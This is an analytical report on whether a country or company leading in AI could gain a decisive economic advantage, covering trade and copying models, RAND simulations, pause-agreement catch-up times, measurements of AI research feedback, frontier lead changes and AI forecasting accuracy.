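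This simple version assumes each country grows entirely on its own, but countries trade, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while the rest of the world traded freely, the rest would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass that mark if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's gives 73 per cent. The ratio is used because the American share is already about a quarter, so it cannot itself rise eightfold.) The United States and its allies already produce more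 than half of world output.

A bare majority would still be a long way from dominance. By the formula above, a bloc with 55 per cent of world output would have to grow about 36-fold to reach 90 per cent, and about 440-fold, or almost nine doublings, to reach 99 per cent. Growth would have to keep accelerating throughout, and the bloc would have to stay together.

A leader that stopped trading would also lose many of its suppliers. Different countries carry out different steps in making advanced computer chips, and none could quickly replace all the others. Davidson supposes that an end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the total, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover the lost output in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms. But the claim that the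 leader would keep its majority assumes that both sides lose about the same share of their output. If a leader with 55 units of output fell to a third and the others, with 45, fell only to half, the leader would have about 18 units and the others 22.5.

Davidson considers copying a more serious obstacle than trade or suppliers. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. Customers who buy access to a developer's AI can also train rival systems on its answers, and buyers of robots or chips can take them apart.

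Companies in the leading country would compete to make such sales, because AI would be most valuable when combined with the world's existing workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are elsewhere. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell workers in German factories how to build better robots. Those robots, and any they go on to build, are then in Germany. The American government could forbid this, but American companies would lose revenue, perhaps to Chinese competitors. He thinks an effort to block such sales is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their restrictions on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

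Outgrowing the world might also set a dangerous precedent for the winners. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer not to start. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy, or a single country, whose government could prevent half of the economy from breaking away.

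He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He does not know whether any country would make that effort or whether it would succeed.

Even a country that pulled ahead might lose its lead once technology reached its limits and others caught up. It could keep the lead by using its temporary superiority to claim new resources, particularly in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If it produced 90 per cent of world output at the time and took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, its lead could become permanent. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources.

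He also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, then more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital, which he values at about $400 trillion. If it acquired $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, the capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that capital would take about a year to double in the period soon after AGI arrived. He later judged the scenario somewhat more plausible, because the company's AI might improve greatly before the nine months began, but he still considers it unlikely. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene.

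The analysis deliberately leaves out military force, which is a large omission if "decisive" means able to rule over others. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's and perhaps 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but nuclear weapons keep the United States from imposing its will on either. Economic growth would let a country dominate such rivals only if it also produced a way to defeat their nuclear weapons.

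### Whether copying would keep pace

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that copying would be too slow to matter. If one country's technology advanced at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers who took its products apart would still work at human speed, and by the time they had copied a product it would be obsolete. He also expected projects run by AI systems to leak much less than human ones, because spies and defectors can only pass on secrets they know, and if AI did all the research, there might be nobody who knew the important ones.

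Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because someone copying a product has more clues than someone designing it from nothing. The two were partly imagining different situations. Kokotajlo had in mind a country that alone had superhuman AI for months or years, and Davidson agreed that reverse engineering might well be too slow then.

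In the earlier copying example, when both rivals grew ten times as fast, the leader ended up far ahead if copying stayed at its old pace, but only slightly ahead if copying sped up to match.

They still disagreed about factories and robots. Davidson expected progress in AI software to level off eventually, letting followers catch up. If building up industry took many more years, they would still have time to compete. Kokotajlo expected industry to grow so fast that a six-month lead in AI could give the leader more than half of the world's useful capital. Davidson also thought that specialised suppliers would have bargaining power. For example, the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, could refuse a bad offer from the leader and wait six months to deal with the second-placed project. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around ASML, for example by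 paying its suppliers to work for the leader instead.

A leader that grows by trading faces a further difficulty, because trade also enriches its partners. Suppose the leader has 1 unit of a world economy of 100, and trade adds 1 unit to the leader and 1 unit to the rest of the world combined. The leader doubles in size while the rest of the world grows by about 1 per cent. Once the leader has half of the world economy, an equal split of the gains makes both grow at the same rate, so the leader's share stops rising. Small companies and poor countries can therefore grow much faster than the world around them for decades, but not indefinitely.

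In Davidson's analysis, a leader could start to outgrow the others without trading once it reached this limit of half the economy. The limit also assumes that the gains from trade are split equally, but a company with a monopoly on advanced AI might demand most of them. If it received 90 per cent of all the gains, and trade were the only source of growth, its share of the economy would approach 90 per cent. Competition between several AI companies would leave more for the people and countries that bought from them.

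### RAND's simulations

Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which the research organisation RAND published in February 2026, models when a lead would widen on its own. There is a leading bloc and a following bloc, each of which could be a single country. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it.

A lead can reinforce itself in three ways, though copying works against all of them. In an intelligence explosion, better AI directly speeds up the research that improves AI. In what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, wide use of AI generates data and experience, which improve the technology and encourage still wider use. In a hardware moat, income from AI pays for more chips and data centres, which allow wider use and bring in more income.

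The model's simplest case, in which hardware is plentiful and any temporary head start has ended, needs only two equations. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs:

dx/dt = λₓx + βz and dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z.

A negative λ (lambda) means that a gap tends to close by itself, for instance through copying. At λ = −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years. β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology widens its use. Both gaps close in the long run only if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is greater than βρ.

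Suppose both λs are −0.14, so each gap would halve in about five years without the other's influence. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps still close, but they take about 17 years to halve. If both are 0.2, the gaps grow by about 6 per cent a year, and a ratio of 1.1 in both quality and use becomes 1.21 after about 12 years and 1.46 after about 23. The lead compounds here even though AI never directly speeds up AI research.

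An intelligence explosion makes λₓ itself positive. If λₓ were 0.3 per year, a quality ratio of 1.1 would grow to 100 in about 13 years, even if wider use added nothing.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma ran the full model with 4,000 combinations of parameter values and counted how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's with the gap still widening. This happened in 40 to 60 per cent of the simulations, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded to it.

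About 96 per cent of those cases involved AI that directly sped up its own improvement. Only 82 of the 4,000 simulations reached the gap without it, nearly all through the hardware moat. The median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one, though some cases with an explosion took only three years.

These percentages depend on the range of values a researcher chooses to test, so they are not probabilities that a real country will become dominant. If λₓ were equally likely to take any value from −0.2 to 0.2, AI quality would reinforce itself in half of the simulations. If the range ran from −0.2 to 0.05, it would do so in only a fifth, and far fewer simulations would end with a hundredfold gap. Nobody knows which range is right, so Sytsma describes the results as showing "structural dynamics rather than calibrated forecasts".

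Several simplifications also favour divergence. The model keeps the strength of copying constant as the gap widens, although a follower with more to copy might catch up faster. Sytsma notes that allowing for this would make divergence less common and turn some endless divergence into a very large but limited gap. The model also leaves out third countries and alliances, and it assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that people can use it safely. An appendix finds that a decisive advantage remains possible when AI is an imperfect substitute for people. The model measures income, and a bloc with much lower income could still have enough weapons to defend itself.

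The simulations are more informative about which responses might help a follower. In cases where the lead came from wider use and investment, slowing the leader's AI research and restricting its hardware expansion prevented a hundredfold gap more than 90 per cent of the time, even if the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own. In cases with an intelligence explosion, the same response worked only 12 per cent of the time. A follower that acts early has a smaller gap to close and weaker feedback to overcome. But acting early is difficult, because a small gap that will keep growing looks much like one that will soon disappear.

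### Amodei's claim about temporary leads

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, used a version of the compounding argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* to argue that American restrictions on exporting chips to China had become even more important. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that matched some of the abilities of leading American systems, and many people took this as a sign that the restrictions had failed.

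He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get enough chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems for a time. He wrote that it was unclear whether this period of American dominance would last, but that because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI, there was at least a possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

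Amodei did not expect equality to be stable either. He thought that if both countries had such AI, China might devote more talent and money to its military uses and, with the help of its large industrial base, take a commanding lead. He said he wanted to keep China from becoming militarily dominant, not to deny it AI's scientific and medical benefits. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but he denied that the controls were a way to avoid competition.

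His argument does not depend on the United States keeping its ideas secret. He acknowledged that R1 essentially reproduced what OpenAI had done with o1. He thought several companies could do this only because the new training method was still cheap, and that fewer would be able to as spending on it rose from millions of dollars to billions. A follower may copy a method within months but still lack the chips to use it on the same scale.

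The RAND simulations partly support this, since without an intelligence explosion, a lead grew mainly through reinvestment in hardware. They also suggest a weakness in relying on chip controls alone. As *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out, China could gain an advantage by using AI more widely and building more infrastructure, even if its best models trailed American ones.

### Lag and catch-up time

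*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a possible agreement to pause AI development. It distinguishes the lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. The two can differ, so a follower six months behind would not necessarily need six months to catch up if the leader stopped.

They differ because the follower advances partly by its own research and partly by learning from the leader. In Gan's model, learning closes a fixed fraction δ (delta) of the remaining gap each month. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to learn and depends more on its own research. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant rate a and the gap is G when the leader halts, the catch-up time is

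ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and gets 80 per cent of its progress from the leader. If the leader halted and the follower kept its current pace, it would catch up in six months. If it immediately had to rely on its own research alone, it would take 30 months. In the model, the follower's progress slows gradually, and it catches up in about 12 months.

Gan's full version also allows research to speed up as AI and computing power improve. With the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, which come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the follower must get about 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader. Nobody has measured that share directly. If the catch-up time stayed at 12 months, the simple formula would put the share at 94 per cent for a four-month lag and 58 per cent for an eight-month lag.

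Sharing discoveries helps the follower keep up while both advance, as in Kokotajlo's corrected model, but it also leaves the follower dependent on someone else's work. In Gan's example, the leader normally uses half of its computing power to make AI more capable. It could cut that share to less than 1 per cent and stay ahead, because the follower's own research is so much slower.

Access to chips makes a large difference here too. A follower six months behind a leader that has halted would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader.

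The catch-up time also shrinks during a pause in which both sides agree to stop improving their AI but continue to acquire chips, even though the gap in capability stays the same. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year. A follower that secretly broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. It would need about 8.6 months if it waited a year to break the agreement, and 5.7 if it waited two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a violation would find one that began at the start of the pause before the follower caught up, but would be too late for one that began a year later.

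Catching up would not necessarily decide the outcome. In one of Gan's calculations, the follower cheats on a 36-month pause from the first day, while the leader observes it in full. The follower overtakes the leader but then slows down because it has nobody ahead to learn from. The leader resumes work and, in the fortieth month, still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if it could use its better AI to stop the leader before then.

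## What the AI race has shown so far

In the models of takeoff, a leader pulls away if its progress speeds up its own further progress and its rivals cannot copy its advances quickly enough. Researchers can now roughly measure both conditions by estimating how much improvements in AI raise the productivity of AI research and tracking how far apart rival developers' systems are.

### When AI research feeds on itself

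Developers have used AI to help build AI for years, so some feedback exists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong that feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. For example, if 1 per cent more researchers make 0.5 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

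In the most important loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same computing power, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities of these two steps. If a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in capability raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.3 per cent, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3, or 0.6.

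Past discoveries also affect later ones directly, by providing tools or using up the easy ideas. If this direct effect has a strength of 0.2, the two loops add up to 0.8. Because the total is below 1, progress slows in percentage terms unless developers keep adding researchers and chips. If AI became more useful and the 0.3 rose to 0.5, the total would be 1.2, and progress would accelerate by itself.

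The mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. But even fully automated research would not be enough to cause one if new ideas became harder to find too quickly.

### How strong the feedback is

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Training with ten times as much computing power adds about 15 points. They assumed that a tenfold improvement in algorithms adds the same amount, and that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. Under these assumptions, the condition holds if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

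The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that estimate is right and AI gave them no benefit in early 2025, their productivity rose by an average of 9 per cent per point. Meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

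Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be strengthening. They call the calculation very rough, and changing a single assumption can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain so far per point |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 15% | 9% |
| Staff became 1.4 times as productive, not four times | 15% | 2% |
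| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% |

All of these alternatives are plausible. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and one recent estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

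Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the published figures imply a shortfall of less than twofold. With the 1.4-fold productivity gain, the shortfall would be about sevenfold. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how far to trust developers' reports of their own productivity.

Other measures that Anthropic reports have also risen. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that success rates on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can rerun published research and get the same results, went from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite a company comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the previous year's models. They also cite Anthropic's figure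 that its engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That does not mean they made eight times as much progress, because human review of the code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The recent pace of AI progress does not show whether self-sustaining feedback has begun. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, OpenAI's best score rose by 11 points in eight and a half months, or about 16 points a year. The computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add 9 to 10 points a year. A threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would add another 7. These two trends could account for all of the recent progress, though developers have published little about their training runs since 2024.

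Feedback could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power needed for that process, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". They also find it plausible that AI will improve faster at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, than at work that matters more to the wider economy. A developer could then have a growing lead in AI research without a similar lead in economic or military power.

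Developers can also use income from AI to buy more chips, as in the RAND simulations. This helps a leader only if its extra capability brings in extra money, and at present much of what developers spend comes from investors who expect future returns.

Forecasts also vary widely. In August 2025, specialists gave a median probability of 20 per cent that growth in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple in speed by 2029, while experienced forecasters gave a median of 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

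### Acceleration without a runaway leader

A whole field can accelerate even if no developer could do so alone. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback with a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic:

R = χa/σ.

Here, *a* measures how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, while below 1 the effects fade.

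If a is 3, σ is 2 and half of the potential gain survives, R is 0.75. If the developer organised its work better and 80 per cent survived, R would rise to 1.2 without any improvement in its AI. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers and buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that R is above 1, and a developer that has just passed that threshold may look no different from its rivals.

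Suppose there are two developers, each with an R of 0.8, and that each improvement at one also produces an improvement 0.3 times as large at the other. An improvement worth 100 units at the first developer leads to improvements of 80 units at the first and 30 at the second in the next cycle, then 73 and 48 in the cycle after that. The total rises by 10 per cent each cycle, whereas without sharing it would fall by 20 per cent.

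The sharing that accelerates the field also shrinks the advantage the first developer gained from its discovery, from 100 to 50 and then 25. Because Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, the ratio between the developers' capabilities falls too.

Burtsev simulated groups of developers with different amounts of sharing. In a group of closed laboratories, small differences in feedback gradually widened the gaps between developers. The first developer to reach superintelligence took about 6.1 years to get there from human-level AI, compared with 2.8 years in an open group, even though the open group put less effort into research. In his single-developer simulations, self-amplification stopped once further progress became hard enough. He chose the simulations' values to illustrate the mechanism, so the times are not forecasts. Nobody has measured how much one developer's improvements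 raise another's research productivity.

### How often the lead changes hands

The research organisation Epoch AI, which produces the capabilities index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed in first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model spent about seven weeks at the top.

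The leading model can change while the leading company stays the same. In April 2026, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.4 Pro, and both came from OpenAI.

Some changes in the lead also fall within the margin of error. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. A later version of Epoch AI's table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and the plausible range for each score is more than 10 points wide. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points in one version, enough for first place when the model came out in February 2026. In the later version it has 155.1, behind models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released two weeks earlier. Epoch AI says scores can shift slightly as new results come in, even for models with no new data of their own.

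Seven weeks at the top also partly reflects how often companies release models. Suppose a company is always three months ahead in its research but releases a model only every six months. A rival could take first place five months after one of those releases, even though the company had something better in development.

User votes also show a close race. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481, with xAI and Google in between. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek were a little further back, at 1,449 and 1,424. If Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's best model to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61 per cent. Such votes may understate differences on difficult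 work, because every leading model can answer many questions well.

The evidence rules out one simple version of the compounding argument, in which whoever gets slightly ahead in AI soon pulls far ahead of everyone else. OpenAI lost first place even though GPT-4 had a long lead by the field's standards. But a few companies could still be in a close race with each other while the gap between them and everyone else grows.

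### How far behind the followers are

The lead among countries has been more stable. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The United States has therefore stayed ahead for years, but China has remained close.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also fairly close to the best closed models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed by about four months, with an average gap of 8 points. By the conversion Cunningham and colleagues use, 8 points corresponds to about 3.4 times as much effective computing power.

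The four-month estimate of the lag is uncertain. At 16 points a year, gaining 8 points would take six months rather than four. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are about 8 points apart, came out more than eight months apart. Frontier scores rise in jumps, so the estimate also depends on whether one measures the gap on a given day or the time since the leader first reached the follower's level.

The open models' lag has grown again after shrinking. Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model's advantage over the best open-weight one rose from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026. Public tests may also make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are, since developers can train their models to do well on particular tests.

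Followers have used far less computing power to train models that match those of earlier leaders. Epoch AI lists estimates of the computing power used to train each model.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 septillion | 147.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 septillion | 148.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 septillion | 150.0 |
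| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 septillion | 149.7 |

If the estimates are right, Moonshot matched Grok 4 about half a year later with less than an eightieth of the computing power, and DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5 with about a seventh. Epoch AI labels the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but even large errors would leave the followers' training runs much smaller. In this respect AI resembles the products Edwin Mansfield studied, which were usually cheaper to copy than to invent.

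### Why cheaper models might catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns to computing power will eventually bring models with small budgets close to the best ones, even if the richest developers keep increasing their spending.

They measure a language model's error by how badly it predicts text. For a model trained with C operations, the error is about

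1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of computing power can reduce the error below 1.7. Training with ten times as much computing power reduces the error above that level by about 30 per cent, so each tenfold increase removes less error than the one before.

Suppose two developers each start with a yearly budget of $1,000. Every year, better chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4 and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8, so a developer with a fixed budget gets 3.9 times as much effective computing power as the year before. If the second developer also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year, it gets about 14 times as much.

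| Years | Richer developer's advantage in computing power | Avoidable error, fixed budget | Avoidable error, growing budget | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 15 | 200 million times | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 |

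The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the richer developer's advantage in computing power keeps growing. With an older estimate of how quickly returns diminish, the peak comes after about ten years.

Gundlach and colleagues base their conclusion on the gap between the two models' errors, but the ratio between those errors keeps rising. Which one matters depends on the task. If both models can already answer a question, a slightly smaller error makes little difference. But on a long task in which every step must succeed, an agent with a seventh of the error rate can complete a chain about seven times as long. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues find that the richer developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. The table measures avoidable error in predicting text, which differs from the error rate on a real task, so it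 does not show how much longer the chains would be.

The argument also assumes that small developers benefit from better algorithms as much as large ones do. Gundlach and other researchers, in later work that Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. With those rates in the formula, the gap would peak at 0.36 instead of 0.20, and after ten years it would be 0.25 instead of 0.09. The models would eventually converge, but much more slowly. If leading developers kept their best algorithms secret, convergence would take even longer.

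The paper's own data give mixed support. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (words or parts of words), the best quickly approached the best models at any price on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But this shows only that nearly the best AI is cheap to use. To study the cost of building it, the researchers had to use a model's size as a rough guide to its training cost. They called those results inconclusive, and the performance gap seemed to be constant or growing.

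Gundlach and colleagues also name cases where their model may fail. It describes AI that learns to predict a fixed body of human writing, which can teach only a limited number of abilities. Developers now also train AI by trial and error, or on data from other AI systems, which can teach it skills no human text contains. The model may also fail in contests, where a small difference in skill can produce a large difference in wins, so a player with rapidly growing computing power might keep pulling away from its opponent. That advantage may still shrink once both sides approach perfect play.

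### What public scores leave out

A developer's best system may not be public. Epoch AI lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics but gives it no score. If scores rise 16 points a year, a model kept private for four months could be about 5 points better than anything its developer has released, far more than the 0.3 points between the two highest scores. Fudenberg and Koh showed that such secrecy matters because it lets a company extend its lead before rivals respond. Comparisons of released models would show this lead only after the model's release.

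Scores also leave out how many copies of a model its developer can run. Suppose two companies have equally capable AI, but one has ten times as many chips for running it. That company can try many more research ideas at once, even though the index shows a tie. Its advantage would probably be less than tenfold, because experiments also need chips and people still have to check some of the work. A follower that matches the leader's model with a small training run has therefore not matched the leader's research capacity or revenue.

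Finally, a leader's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in months stays the same. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the highest scores rose by about 10 points a year. From then until April 2026, they rose by about 16 points a year. A follower that stayed seven months behind would have gone from trailing by about 6 points to about 9. The leader's advantage in effective computing power would have grown from about 2.4 times to 4.2 times. If progress then doubled in speed and the lag stayed at seven months, that advantage would reach about 18 times.

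## AI systems compared with individual people

An AI system slightly better than the best person wins nearly every time in some tasks, but in others it gets much the same results as a competent professional. The size of one AI developer's lead over another is a poor guide to how much a system gains by being better than people.

### The narrow human range

One reason to expect AI to overtake human experts quickly is that people differ little in absolute ability. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared people near the top and bottom of the population on many measurable abilities, such as running speed, and found that the best in a thousand were usually only two or three times as good as the worst. Gwern gives the example of repeating digits backwards, where people's limits range from about three digits to seven. Yet such differences help determine who becomes rich or does leading research.

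Gwern thinks AI progress often surprises observers because the range of human ability is narrow. Systems below that range all look equally bad, so people don't notice them improving. Once a system enters the range, people can judge it, but a small further improvement takes it past the best humans.

How long a system takes to cross the range of human ability also depends on how fast it improves. If its ability doubled every year, it would cross a threefold range in 19 months, but if its ability grew by 10 per cent a year, it would need more than 11 years. Chess programs took about 30 years to go from first beating a person in a tournament to beating the world champion.

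The essay *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that small improvements matter most near the top of the range of ability. In 1905, while working full-time in a patent office, Albert Einstein explained Brownian motion, proposed that light comes in discrete quanta, and introduced special relativity. His brain did not need several times as much training as other physicists' brains. The essay argues from this that a small change in an AI system of about Einstein's level could likewise suddenly let it achieve much more.

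Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that anyone at the frontier of human ability will look far ahead of everyone else, whatever the absolute difference. Suppose physicists have already solved every problem up to a difficulty of 100. A newcomer with an ability of 102 can make all the discoveries between 100 and 102, while one at 99 can make none. A 3 per cent difference in ability then separates a revolutionary career from an ordinary one, even if ability has no special threshold.

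Specialisation explains some of the spread too. John von Neumann reportedly envied Einstein's intuition for physics, while Einstein lacked von Neumann's mathematical skill. Another reader suggested that evolution never selected strongly for skill at abstract physics, so a small change in a brain could greatly improve it. Developers already train AI for abstract reasoning, which would leave less room for a similar jump. Training matters as well. Most people a thousand years ago could not read or do written arithmetic, and schooling changed that even though people's brains at birth have changed little.

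Luck can produce large differences even between equals. If 1,000 equally able scientists each had a 1 per cent chance of a major discovery every year for 30 years, about 740 would never make one, while about three would make three or more and look like geniuses.

The achievements of exceptional people are therefore weak evidence that AI will suddenly leap ahead once it reaches their level. The frontier effect could still be important for AI, because a person can usually be the first to reach new problems in only one or two fields, whereas a single AI system can train in all of them.

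### Forecasting and the role of chance

Chance limits how well anyone can do at some tasks. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given everything anyone could know, a perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and scores 0.21 on average, which no amount of intelligence can improve. Someone who says 60 per cent averages 0.22, and someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In chess, luck plays almost no part and even grandmasters often make mistakes, so engines had much more room to surpass them.

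The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think trained people can already forecast events such as elections almost as accurately as possible. They predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at this, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

Recent forecasting contests mostly show AI becoming as accurate as experts. In early 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared ten professional forecasters with the leading AI systems on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. It combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the AI team scored −1.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI team had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still looked stronger than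 individual AI systems, since nine of the ten beat every system.

In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The people who entered were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning system, yet it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Liang may have been lucky, or the leading systems may already be near the ceiling for forecasting accuracy, in which case large investments would bring little advantage.

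Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them in accuracy. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to adjust for differences between those questions and the ones the AI systems answered later. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with people's performance from two years earlier.

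Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast and an AI system called Cassi came closest.

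A low ceiling would produce this pattern, but so would the design of the test. The entrants had seen a price ten days older than the one they had to beat. Half of the market questions also had prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent, so even a perfect forecaster could have gained little on them.

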